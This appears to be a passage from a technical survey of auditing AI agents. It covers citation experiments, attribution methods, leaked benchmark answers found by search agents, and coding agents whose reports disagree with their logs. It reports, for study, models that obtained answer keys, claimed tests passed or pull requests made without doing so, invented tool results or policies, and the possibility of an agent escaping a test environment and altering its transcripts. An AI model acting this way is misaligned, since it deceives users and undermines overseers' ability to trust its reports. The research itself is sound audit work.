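The documents in these tests came from a single retrieval step, but in *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) edited the traces of an agent that had run its own web searches. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using a search tool that returned five pages at a time. Selvam and Ghosh then selected 113 pairs of pages without seeing the pages' positions or which ones GPT-5.4 had cited. Both pages in a pair came from the same search, and another model had judged that both contained evidence for the same fact. A person later confirmed 103 of the pairs.

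The researchers chose one page in each pair as the target and did not change the other page's text. They placed the target above or below its competitor and formatted it either as plain prose or with headings and lists. This gave four versions of each transcript and 452 trials in total. GPT-5.4 regenerated only the final answer. Before each run, a program checked that the rest of the transcript was identical.

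In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages originally ranked first and 42.8% of those originally ranked fifth. This gap may partly reflect relevance, since search engines tend to put the most relevant pages near the top. When the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair, the higher position raised the target's chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points. In a second test with 56 other pairs, the effect was 0.0 points, with a margin of about five points either way.

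The comparison is imperfect because the average swap moved a page by about two places, while first and fifth are four places apart. In the main test, the ten pairs that were four places apart showed a 30-point effect, but nine such pairs in the second test showed none. The 7.9-point effect was also not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, an auditor who took the original 42.3-point gap as the effect of position would probably overstate that effect several times over.

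Adding headings and lists had a clearer effect. The target received 0.50 more citations per answer than it did as plain prose. The chance that GPT-5.4 cited it at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be noise. The competitor received about as many citations as before, and the total number of citations per answer did not clearly change.

It isn't clear that the layout itself was responsible, because a model wrote both versions and their wording differed. The researchers also tested a version that kept the exact words of the prose and only put each sentence on its own line as a list item. This raised the target's chance of being cited by 6.7 points across all pairs, but lowered it when they repeated the test on a subset.

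Answers varied considerably between runs even without an edit. When the researchers repeated 120 trials, GPT-5.4 changed whether it cited the target in 15% of them and changed the number of citations in 38%. Individual examples are therefore risky to interpret. In one pair, GPT-5.4 cited a US government page about Global Entry, a program for faster border checks, in both runs with the page in first place and in neither run with it in fifth. These four runs fit the expected pattern, but they are still weak evidence about that page.

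### Credit and reliance

*CITECHOICE* measures which page a model cites for a fact, not which page it relied on. In one pair, the target and competitor were both US State Department pages containing the rule that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months after the trip. GPT-5.4 cited the competitor in all four runs, but cited the target only when the target had headings and lists. In every run, GPT-5.4 could have taken the rule from either page or from its training.

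Across all the pairs, the answers included the shared facts about equally often with either version of the target, with a difference of only 0.8 points. The edit changed citations more. A website owner might care about citations for their own sake, but an auditor looking for hidden influences would need a different edit. The auditor could change six months to eight on one of the State Department pages, leave the other alone and see which number the answer gives. Making the edit on the other page instead would show whether the result depends on the page or only on which number seems more plausible.

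### Removing documents and scoring the original answer

The simplest way to compare many documents is to remove each one in turn, a method called leave-one-out. Researchers usually calculate how likely the model would be to write the original statement without the document, rather than generating a new answer each time. This avoids the randomness of generating text, but it requires token probabilities, which Abbas and colleagues note the leading commercial models do not provide.

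Removing sources one at a time is slow when there are hundreds of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many at once:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Create perhaps 32 versions of the input, keeping or removing each source at random with equal probability.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement.
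4. Fit a simple model that predicts this probability from which sources are present.

The simple model has the form

- log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w1v1 + w2v2 + …

where v1 is 1 if the first source is present and 0 if it is not, and w1 is that source's score. The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The fitting method sets most of the scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement. In one example, this allowed the researchers to score 98 sentences with 32 versions of the input.

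With 32 versions, *ContextCite* generally matched or outperformed leave-one-out and the other methods tested. A malicious instruction planted in the text received the highest score more than 95% of the time. The method is well suited to that case because the attack's influence came from one place.

### Two documents with the same fact

Suppose a model answers that a museum opened in 1987. Documents A and B both give that year, and document C lists ticket prices. The model writes "1987" with 90% probability if it has A, B or both, and with 10% probability if it has neither.

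| Documents in the input | Probability of "1987" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 90% | – |
| B and C | 90% | 0 |
| A and C | 90% | 0 |
| A and B | 90% | 0 |
| C only | 10% | −80 points |

Leave-one-out gives every document a score of zero, so A and B look as irrelevant as the ticket prices. Their zeros are correct only in the sense that removing either document changes nothing while the other remains. Removing both lowers the probability by 80 points, so together they did influence the answer.

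Random removal does better because some versions of the input omit both documents. The log-odds are about 2.2 when the probability is 90% and −2.2 when it is 10%. With A present, they are always 2.2. With A absent, they average zero, because they are 2.2 in the half of the versions that include B and −2.2 in the other half. If the simple model is fitted to all eight combinations without the step that favors zero scores, A therefore gets a score of 2.2. B also gets 2.2 and C gets zero, which correctly identifies the two documents that matter.

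The predictions are still wrong. The simple model assumes that the effects of A and B add up, so it predicts a probability of 96% with both, 75% with one and 25% with neither. An auditor would conclude that removing A lowers the probability by 21 points, when it has no effect.

More copies make the problem worse, because each additional copy halves the scores. If five documents contain the year, a random version of the input omits all five once in 32 times on average. There is a 36% chance that 32 random versions all contain the year at least once, in which case *ContextCite* would find no effect.

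Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some of the random versions and checking how well the simple model predicts them. In the museum example, this check would expose the wrong predictions, but with five copies it could miss them, because every version set aside might also contain the year.

### Dividing the credit

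Some later methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A document's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the probability when added to the input, taken over every order in which the documents could be added. In the museum example, A adds 80 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after. A and B therefore get 40 points each, and C gets none.

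This seems a fair division, and *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a version of it for sharing credit among the sources of AI search answers. But A's 40 points don't measure the effect of removing A. A publisher seeking payment for a contribution therefore needs a different number from an auditor checking whether a page was necessary.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. Three documents have eight possible combinations, but 40 pages, roughly the number Grok retrieved per answer in the donated conversations, have more than a trillion. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds leave-one-out less accurate, but recommends it when computing power is limited.

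Search results are often redundant, so auditors should expect more than one page to support the same fact. In Selvam and Ghosh's transcripts, 76% of the pages they reviewed contained evidence for at least one fact that the answer needed. Across 125 questions, they found at least 1,894 pairs of pages that shared such a fact.

The same fact can also appear several times in one long document. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) therefore compares hiding one copy with hiding all of them, and counts the correct answers that survive the first edit but not the second. It also examines a test set for attribution methods. The test set's creators had hidden parts of documents to find the source of each answer, and discarded ambiguous cases. They kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated. Methods that handle repeated facts poorly could therefore do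 better on that set than in practice.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether *ContextCite* could identify the claims that came from memory in their experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, and leave-one-out scored 0.541. They think redundancy partly explains the low scores. The test is somewhat harsh on *ContextCite*, which measures how much each source contributes to a statement and was not designed to detect whether a model would stick to its memory when the sources disagree.

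An auditor can reduce the problem by grouping documents that contain the same fact and removing each group together. The auditor has to know which fact to look for, and the group has to include paraphrases, titles and snippets. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may have learned the fact in training.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, followed by "He sometimes visits San Francisco." If an investigator deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" appears to mean John. Their method can also miss a source's influence when it passes through an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the method may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from the birth year it has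 already written.

### What a live agent would do differently

A frozen trace keeps the agent's searches and their results the same after the edit. A live agent might have searched for something else.

Suppose an agent is looking for a robot vacuum cleaner, and the first page it reads recommends a little-known brand. The agent searches for that brand, finds three reviews and recommends it. If an auditor deletes the first page from the saved trace and regenerates the answer, the three reviews will still be there and the agent will probably still recommend the brand. The agent might never have searched for the brand without the first page, but the page will seem to have had no influence. The saved queries also still contain the brand's name, much as the unedited titles in Abbas and colleagues' first experiment still contained the original year.

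Replay can also exaggerate an influence. If an auditor removes the only page that gives the price of Global Entry, the regenerated answer may omit the price. A live agent could search again for the missing price.

*CITECHOICE* has the same limitation. Selvam and Ghosh note that it can't show whether adding headings to a real web page would change how a search engine ranks the page or what the agent searches for next.

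Alternatively, an auditor can keep everything before the edit and let the agent continue freely from there. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this with reasoning text, replacing one step with a contradictory one and regenerating the steps that follow. With a retrieved page, the same approach would measure the page's total effect, including its effect on later searches. A frozen replay measures only the page's effect on the final answer, given the searches the agent actually ran. In the vacuum cleaner example, the total effect could be large and the effect measured by frozen replay close to zero.

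Letting the agent continue adds a lot of noise. In Chen and Koudas's tests, repeated ChatGPT runs rarely used the same search queries, so the auditor would need many continuations with the page and many without it. The web may also change during the runs, so it helps to alternate between the two conditions.

Either approach requires the text that the model received. Selvam and Ghosh had this text because they supplied the search tool and saved its results. Anthropic's own search tool returns encrypted page text that developers can't edit. They would have to download the pages again and supply them as ordinary documents, which could change how the model treats them.

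## Browsing benchmarks: leaked answers and answers already known

People who test AI models usually have the complete log of each run and the correct answer to each question, both of which an outside auditor of a chatbot lacks. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and report the share that a model gets right. Search agents, which run many searches and read many pages before answering, have caused two opposite problems for these tests. Some agents have found a benchmark's answers online, which testers can detect from the log but not from the score. Agents have also run long searches on questions they can sometimes answer without searching, so the log can make the research look more important than it was.

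### Benchmark answers on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the first problem "search-time contamination", in which a search returns material from the benchmark itself that contains clues to an answer. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on several benchmarks and looked for retrieved pages on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, with the benchmark's name in the address. The agents retrieved such pages for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

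Two of the agents were at least 10 percentage points more accurate on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents did no better on questions with a leaked copy than on the others, yet blocking Hugging Face still lowered one agent's accuracy. The leaked questions may have been harder than average, which would have hidden the benefit of the leak when they were compared with the other questions.

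### Three kinds of leakage

A Hugging Face address in a log doesn't establish that the agent saw an answer, and answers also leak through other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three kinds of leakage in 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** A search returns an address associated with a benchmark or with exam questions. A program looks for dataset names, sites such as GitHub and Quizlet, and words such as "quiz" and "test".
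- **Question-context leakage:** A page contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** A page contains both the question and the correct answer. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the retrieved text and flags it only if it repeats long parts of the question word for word and gives the answer alongside. A similar question about a patient of a different age does not count.

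Most of the tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. They chose it partly because its queries, pages and reasoning text are all visible.

The metadata test is very broad. It flagged 30% to 74% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and a search for "test" in a web address could presumably match a hospital's page about blood tests. The agent did better on flagged questions in four benchmarks and worse in the other two, so the flag is weak evidence that a leak helped.

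Explicit answers leaked for about 1% to 3% of questions in four of the benchmarks, 8% in another and 24% in MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. To check DeepSeek's judgments, people labeled the runs for 160 questions from the Medbullets benchmark. Every leak DeepSeek had flagged was real (100% precision), and it had found 83% of the real leaks (its recall). But it flagged only 10 steps in all of Medbullets, so the recall figure is based on at most 12 real leaks. For MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, people reviewed only the flagged steps and confirmed 95% of them, which doesn't measure how many leaks DeepSeek missed there.

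### How much leaks raised the scores

Tongyi usually gave the correct answer after retrieving it. On MedQA, its working answer was right 8% of the time before an explicit leak and 90% of the time one step later. The 8% figure is misleadingly low because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet proposed an answer.

Some websites list a question's options in a different order, which sometimes misled the agent until it reasoned for another step or two. A wrong letter that matches the leaked page would be better evidence of copying than a right one, because the agent could have worked out the right answer itself.

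Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those with no sign of leakage. These scores cover different sets of questions, so comparing them has the same weakness as Han and colleagues' first comparison.

Explicit leaks can explain only about half of the gap. They affected three of the 149 questions, and counting all three answers as wrong would lower the score from 24.8% to 22.8%. The remaining two points could come from weaker leaks, explicit leaks that DeepSeek missed, or easier questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, by contrast, scores were higher on the questions that had no sign of leakage.

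MedMCQA allows a somewhat better estimate because so many of its answers leaked. Tongyi correctly answered 95% of the questions with explicit leaks and 85% of the others. If both groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.5 points.

The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, it opened pages that contained both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the excess fraction for search as a whole was only 2%. Someone reviewing the logs would reasonably suspect those 60 answers, but Gemini could probably have answered nearly all of those questions without search, though it may still have copied some of the answers. Its high score without search could also reflect copies of MedQA in its training data, since the benchmark dates from 2020.

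Another agent, Valyu, searches curated sources. The researchers found no leaks in its 100 MedQA runs, but they found leaks in most of its runs on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers. (They give the rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another.) It's debatable whether these were leaks, because PubMedQA normally gives the model the abstract to answer from, so an agent that finds the abstract has arguably done the task well.

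### Anthropic's corrections to its scores

Anthropic used logs to correct its scores on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require a lot of browsing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the corrections, which followed an improved search for cheating in the transcripts.

The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% after the improved search found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked all three as wrong without rerunning them.

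A team of Claude agents had scored higher, but Anthropic found 11 questions with leaked answers in its run. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The team still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Both corrections equal three questions, but the first counts every exposure to a leaked solution as a wrong answer, while the second removes the leak and counts only the answers that then fail. The second is closer to measuring influence. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the team's score would have fallen to 85.94%. Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 flagged answers from a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed correct in the same kind of rerun.

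One rerun per question is weak evidence. A system that answers 86.6% of questions correctly would fail one or two of 11 typical questions by chance. The flagged questions may also be harder than average, if agents are more likely to come across leaked solutions during long searches.

The Decoder reported that the model identified the test and obtained its answer key in two runs. A reader who saw only the final answers would have had no reason to treat the answers from those runs differently from other correct answers.

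A complete log is useful only if someone finds the relevant entry. Anthropic's earlier search missed the three single-agent cases, even though the evidence was in the transcripts. For Humanity's Last Exam, the company blocked a list of websites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. A later version of that process found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

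The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, searched its old logs in a similar way. A language model read the transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring.

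Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that testers should report search-time leaks with each score. A benchmark's creators can't certify that it is free of such leaks, because a leak depends on what a particular agent retrieved in a particular run. Keeping the questions secret during training doesn't help if the agent can find them during the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the transcripts of every run, but add that this is not enough if an agent has broken out of its test environment and could have altered the transcripts.

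### Questions that models can answer without searching

A transcript review can find an answer that the agent retrieved, but not one it learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this problem by comparing search agents with the same models without tools (a closed-book test).

The researchers gave each model four attempts at every question and counted the question as solved if at least one attempt was correct. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest result on BrowseComp without tools, solving 44.5% of the questions. This measure is generous, because a model that got each of those questions right only once in four attempts would be correct on only about 11% of all its attempts.

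Other models can also answer some BrowseComp questions without searching. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 24.0% with no tools and no reasoning text, and 86.9% with search.

Models with similar final scores can also differ widely on the closed-book test. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of the BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax solved 44.5% and DeepSeek solved 20.4%. Search therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, which gives excess fractions of 39% and 71% of their scores with tools. An auditor could not see this difference from the logs alone if both were full of searches and supporting pages.

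Some benchmark designers try to remove questions that models can answer from memory. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) discards questions that agents answer correctly without searching. This could leave in questions for which an agent searches even though it can answer from memory.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find earlier papers that inspired a new one. It keeps its questions and measures how much leaked or remembered answers could help. In its closed-book test, the model receives the new paper's title and abstract and names up to 30 earlier papers from memory. The researchers also score the new paper's own bibliography as if it were an agent's answer, which gives an upper limit on the benefit of any leak.

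### Where the queries came from

*LiveBrowseComp* also traces the origin of each search query. It attributes a query to the model if the query's key information first appeared in the model's reasoning, and to retrieval if that information first appeared in a search result. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

The researchers conclude that agents mostly use the web to confirm their own guesses. But a guess in the reasoning text may depend on earlier search results. Suppose a search shows that a film's director was born in a small Norwegian town, and the model combines this with two other clues to guess the director's name. The name would first appear in the model's reasoning, so the next query would count as coming from the model even though a search result had led to it.

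The type of question also matters. BrowseComp questions describe a person or thing without naming it, so even a good human researcher would have to guess names and check them. In the ordinary chatbot conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, later queries drew increasingly on earlier search results.

Agents also seemed to ignore much of the useful evidence they found. After an agent retrieved a document that supported the correct answer, the evidence appeared between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time, depending on the model, in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

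The true rate of use could be higher than a third. An agent might use a document four rounds later, or might not need to mention a second document that supports the same fact. Evidence can also influence an agent that never mentions it, as the patient's sex influenced diagnoses in the thyroid task.

### Searching without the supporting documents

The most surprising result comes from an experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents. For each question, people had identified the documents that support the answer, the irrelevant ones, and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and let the agents search the rest.

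| Model | Solved with no tools | Solved with search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools. On average, the models failed on at least three-quarters of the questions they had solved from memory.

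*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as more evidence that agents depend on what they already know. On this view, an agent forms a guess, looks for confirmation, and gets lost when it finds none. A better agent would notice that the search was useless and keep its original answer.

But an agent that was only looking for confirmation of a strong belief should have kept more of its correct answers. The remaining documents included hard negatives, so they may have led the agents to different answers. If so, the experiment shows that retrieved documents had a large, harmful influence. The researchers partly accept this, writing that such documents can pull agents away from correct answers.

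Other experiments make this explanation plausible. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that misleading passages lower accuracy across models and datasets, even when the passage with the answer is also present. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), changing one retrieved document to contradict the correct answer reduced a model's accuracy on MedQA from 35.1% to 22.8%. But the effect depends on the document, and *MUDDLE* (2026) notes earlier research in which some off-topic documents improved answers.

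The loss in *Sieve and Sage* was about a third of the correct answers, much smaller than the loss in the BrowseComp-Plus experiment. An agent that searches for many rounds reads far more misleading text, which could explain some of the difference, but the instructions may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt included the instruction to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain, whereas the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". Some agents may therefore have thought of the right answer but not given it because they found no support for it.

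The prompts probably don't explain everything, because the two Kimi models used a different search prompt and also lost most of their correct answers. But that prompt might have discouraged guessing too.

The existing logs could help separate these explanations. If an agent's wrong answer appears in one of the hard negatives it retrieved, the document probably misled it. If the agent considered the correct answer in its reasoning but declined to give it, the prompt is a more likely cause. New runs would provide stronger evidence. One set could use the same search prompt with a tool that returns no results, so the agent receives no misleading text. A second set could keep the hard negatives and add the instruction to guess. If accuracy recovered only in the first set, the documents would be responsible, and if it recovered only in the second, the prompt would be.

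### Questions about recent facts

The researchers created a benchmark, also called *LiveBrowseComp*, to make memory less useful. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one obscure fact from the 90 days before they built it. They checked that people could find the answers, and discarded questions that a tester could solve within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are stricter than the results in the closed-book comparison. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score, 51.4%, but scored 37.6% on the new benchmark, ahead of several other models.

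To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers had people attempt both sets using only web search. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally difficult for people, and it supports the view that memory had helped the models on BrowseComp. The new questions could still be harder for the agents alone, for example because the search service they all used might cover recent and obscure pages poorly.

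A model's memory can still influence its searches on the new benchmark, because only some of the clues have to be recent. One question asks for the name of a software product with a security flaw. To find it, the solver has to recognize the World Health Organization from a riddle about its acronym, which a model can do without searching. A model with a closed-book score near zero rarely knows the final answer, but it may still know enough to choose the right search.

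## Coding agents whose reports, logs and executed actions disagree

Search agents mostly read, but coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. When they finish, they write a report on their work, and developers often rely on it instead of reading the whole log.

An auditor who compares a coding agent's report with the harness's log of tool calls can find that they match even when the report is wrong about what happened. The log usually contains each call as the model wrote it, but the program that runs the command may receive something different.

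### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each final report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one tool call, using simple rules where possible and Haiku for the rest. They define omission as the share of tool calls that no claim mentions:

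- omission = 1 − (tool calls matched to a claim / all tool calls)

The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The high omission figure mostly reflects how short the reports are, and it doesn't show that they leave out anything important. The typical session had 59 tool calls, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so four accurate claims about 59 calls give an omission of 0.93. A claim that the agent had updated 12 test files would count as mentioning only one edit.

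Recoverability measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The reader was again Haiku, which listed the kinds of action that the report implied, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The score compares that list with the log:

- recoverability = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average was 0.202, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score. A perfectly accurate list of four actions from a session with 59 would score only 8/63, or 0.13. But the score is generous in that Haiku had to name only the kind of action, not the file or command involved.

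A sparse report is a weak warning sign. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than it resembled the log. Part of this pattern is built into their measure, which compares the order of actions in the plan, log and report. The report can match the plan better than it matches the log only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan.

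### The check that failed

The researchers also had Haiku judge whether the log supported the claims that the rules could not settle, and they judged 99 of those claims by hand. They agreed with Haiku on only 56% of the 99. Haiku found support for 67% of the claims, and the researchers found support for 36%. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

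Haiku's judgments implied that 35.3% of all claims had no support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich publish this figure but draw no conclusion from it about how often reports are false. They argue that Haiku's leniency can only have lowered their omission figure, because Haiku credited agents with too much. This is mostly right, although Haiku also rejected 7 of the 36 claims they thought the log supported.

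The individual cases are more informative than the rate. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), but its log contained no command that would create one.

### False and unsupported claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used people to answer the question that Haiku could not. They sampled 435 reports from the same collection. One researcher compared each report with the log and the conversation before it, and another checked the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. This is close to Haiku's 35.3%, but that is a share of claims, not reports, so neither can be used to confirm the other. The researchers caution that the 37% describes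 their sample and not the whole collection.

They separately studied 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken. Users may notice some kinds of error more easily than others, so the shares could differ in reports that nobody challenged. Still, these results suggest that a bare list of tool calls would miss most of the errors.

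In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these actions, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the user's pull request had not changed. An auditor could find this error only by comparing the destination in the log with the one the user needed.

Language models can help with such comparisons if they have the full log and good instructions. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With a one-sentence request instead, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures could be somewhat high, because the detector may make some of the same errors as the people who labeled the reports.

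Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents and compared the final reports with the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

It isn't clear whether false reports are becoming more common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of the problems developers object to. But the overall rate of problems fell, so the share could have grown even if false reports did not become more frequent.

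Agents did better in some controlled tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small coding tasks with a tempting shortcut. For most setups, there was no run among the 12 in which the agent took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check the log.

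*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also shows how a log of tool calls can miss text that the model received. Claude Code automatically adds a project's rules file to the model's input, without a tool call. In one condition, the agent used a tool call to open the file in only 23 of 60 steps. An auditor might conclude that the agent had not read the rules in the other 37, although the file was already in its input.

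### Tool calls that never ran

Models can also report results from tools they never used. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so, and invented further details when users questioned it.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 older models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and measured how often they reported a result without executing any tool. This happened in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B and up to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably too low, because the rule that identified such runs missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. The tasks did not involve coding, but the problem could affect any agent with a similar harness.

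The harness was largely responsible. It instructed models to start a line with "Action:" to call a tool and with "Final Answer:" when they had finished. Some models wrote both at once, for example a request for the weather in Mumbai followed immediately by a temperature. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so it accepted the temperature and ended the run without calling the weather tool. In 462 of the nine commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model had written an action and a final answer together.

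The model still output a temperature it had not received. But a harness that stopped the model after the action line would have run the tool and returned the real temperature. The interface also affected Qwen2.5-14B, which called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and 93.5% with its native tool-call format.

Some scoring methods miss invented answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram checked whether its answers contained words from a reference text, but the same runs scored 5.6% when a program checked the executed calls and the values in the answers. Many of the invented answers passed the word check because they mentioned the right city or event.

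Transcripts of these runs contain text that looks like a tool call, so an auditor needs a log entry that the harness writes only when the tool runs. *AgentAM* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent for metal 3D printing had no working tool and 80.4% of its runs contained a fake tool call written as ordinary text. In 17.5% of runs, the agent also invented the tool's result. With a neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared, but when asked for the tool's output, the agent still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings in 90% of its answers.

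### Answers after a tool fails

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that always failed. Each question asked for a fictional value, such as an account balance, that the model could not know from training. Across 688 questions, 14.1% of responses either gave a value that the tool result did not support or refused for a false reason, such as an invented policy.

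The status the tool returned made the biggest difference. None of the responses misled the user in these ways when the status was "error", but 45.3% did when it was "ok" and the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]". The researchers count a response as fabrication if it invents a balance, such as $4,182.30, or repeats the unusable text as though it were the balance. A user would probably notice the second problem, so the 45.3% should not be read as the share of responses with a believable false number.

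Telling the model in the prompt to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. But the experiment included only failed tool calls, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. The status line is also a self-report, and some responses correctly declared a failure but then gave a false explanation for it.

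An auditor can catch an account balance that the agent invented by comparing the answer with the tool result. Errors caused by incomplete results are harder to catch. If a tool returns only the first half of a list of transactions and the agent adds them up, the total will match the log but be wrong for the account. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that a monitor that compared answers with tool results missed most claims based on incomplete data. Agents repeated the faulty call in only 55 of 609 runs with incomplete data, so the logs rarely contained a second result to compare.

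### When the executed command differs from the logged one

A correct tool call may still change before it reaches the program it is meant for. A coding agent's command usually passes through the harness, then a wrapper around the shell, and then the shell, which is the program that runs text commands. Each of these can reinterpret quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, looked for such changes in 47,828 Windows shell calls from six developers at one company. Because rerunning the commands could have been dangerous, they sent each one along the same path to a substitute program that only reported what it received. They then parsed the original and received versions to check whether the two meant the same thing, since commands with different text can do the same work.

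Suppose a model wants to run a line of JavaScript that prints the word "test":

- The model writes `console.log("test")`, and the log records it.
- The program receives `console.log(test)`.

Some versions of PowerShell, a Windows shell, can remove quotation marks from code when they pass it to another program. Without the quotation marks around the word "test", the program looks for a variable with that name instead of printing the word, and stops with an error if there isn't one. The error message points to a mistake in the code, although the model wrote the code correctly.

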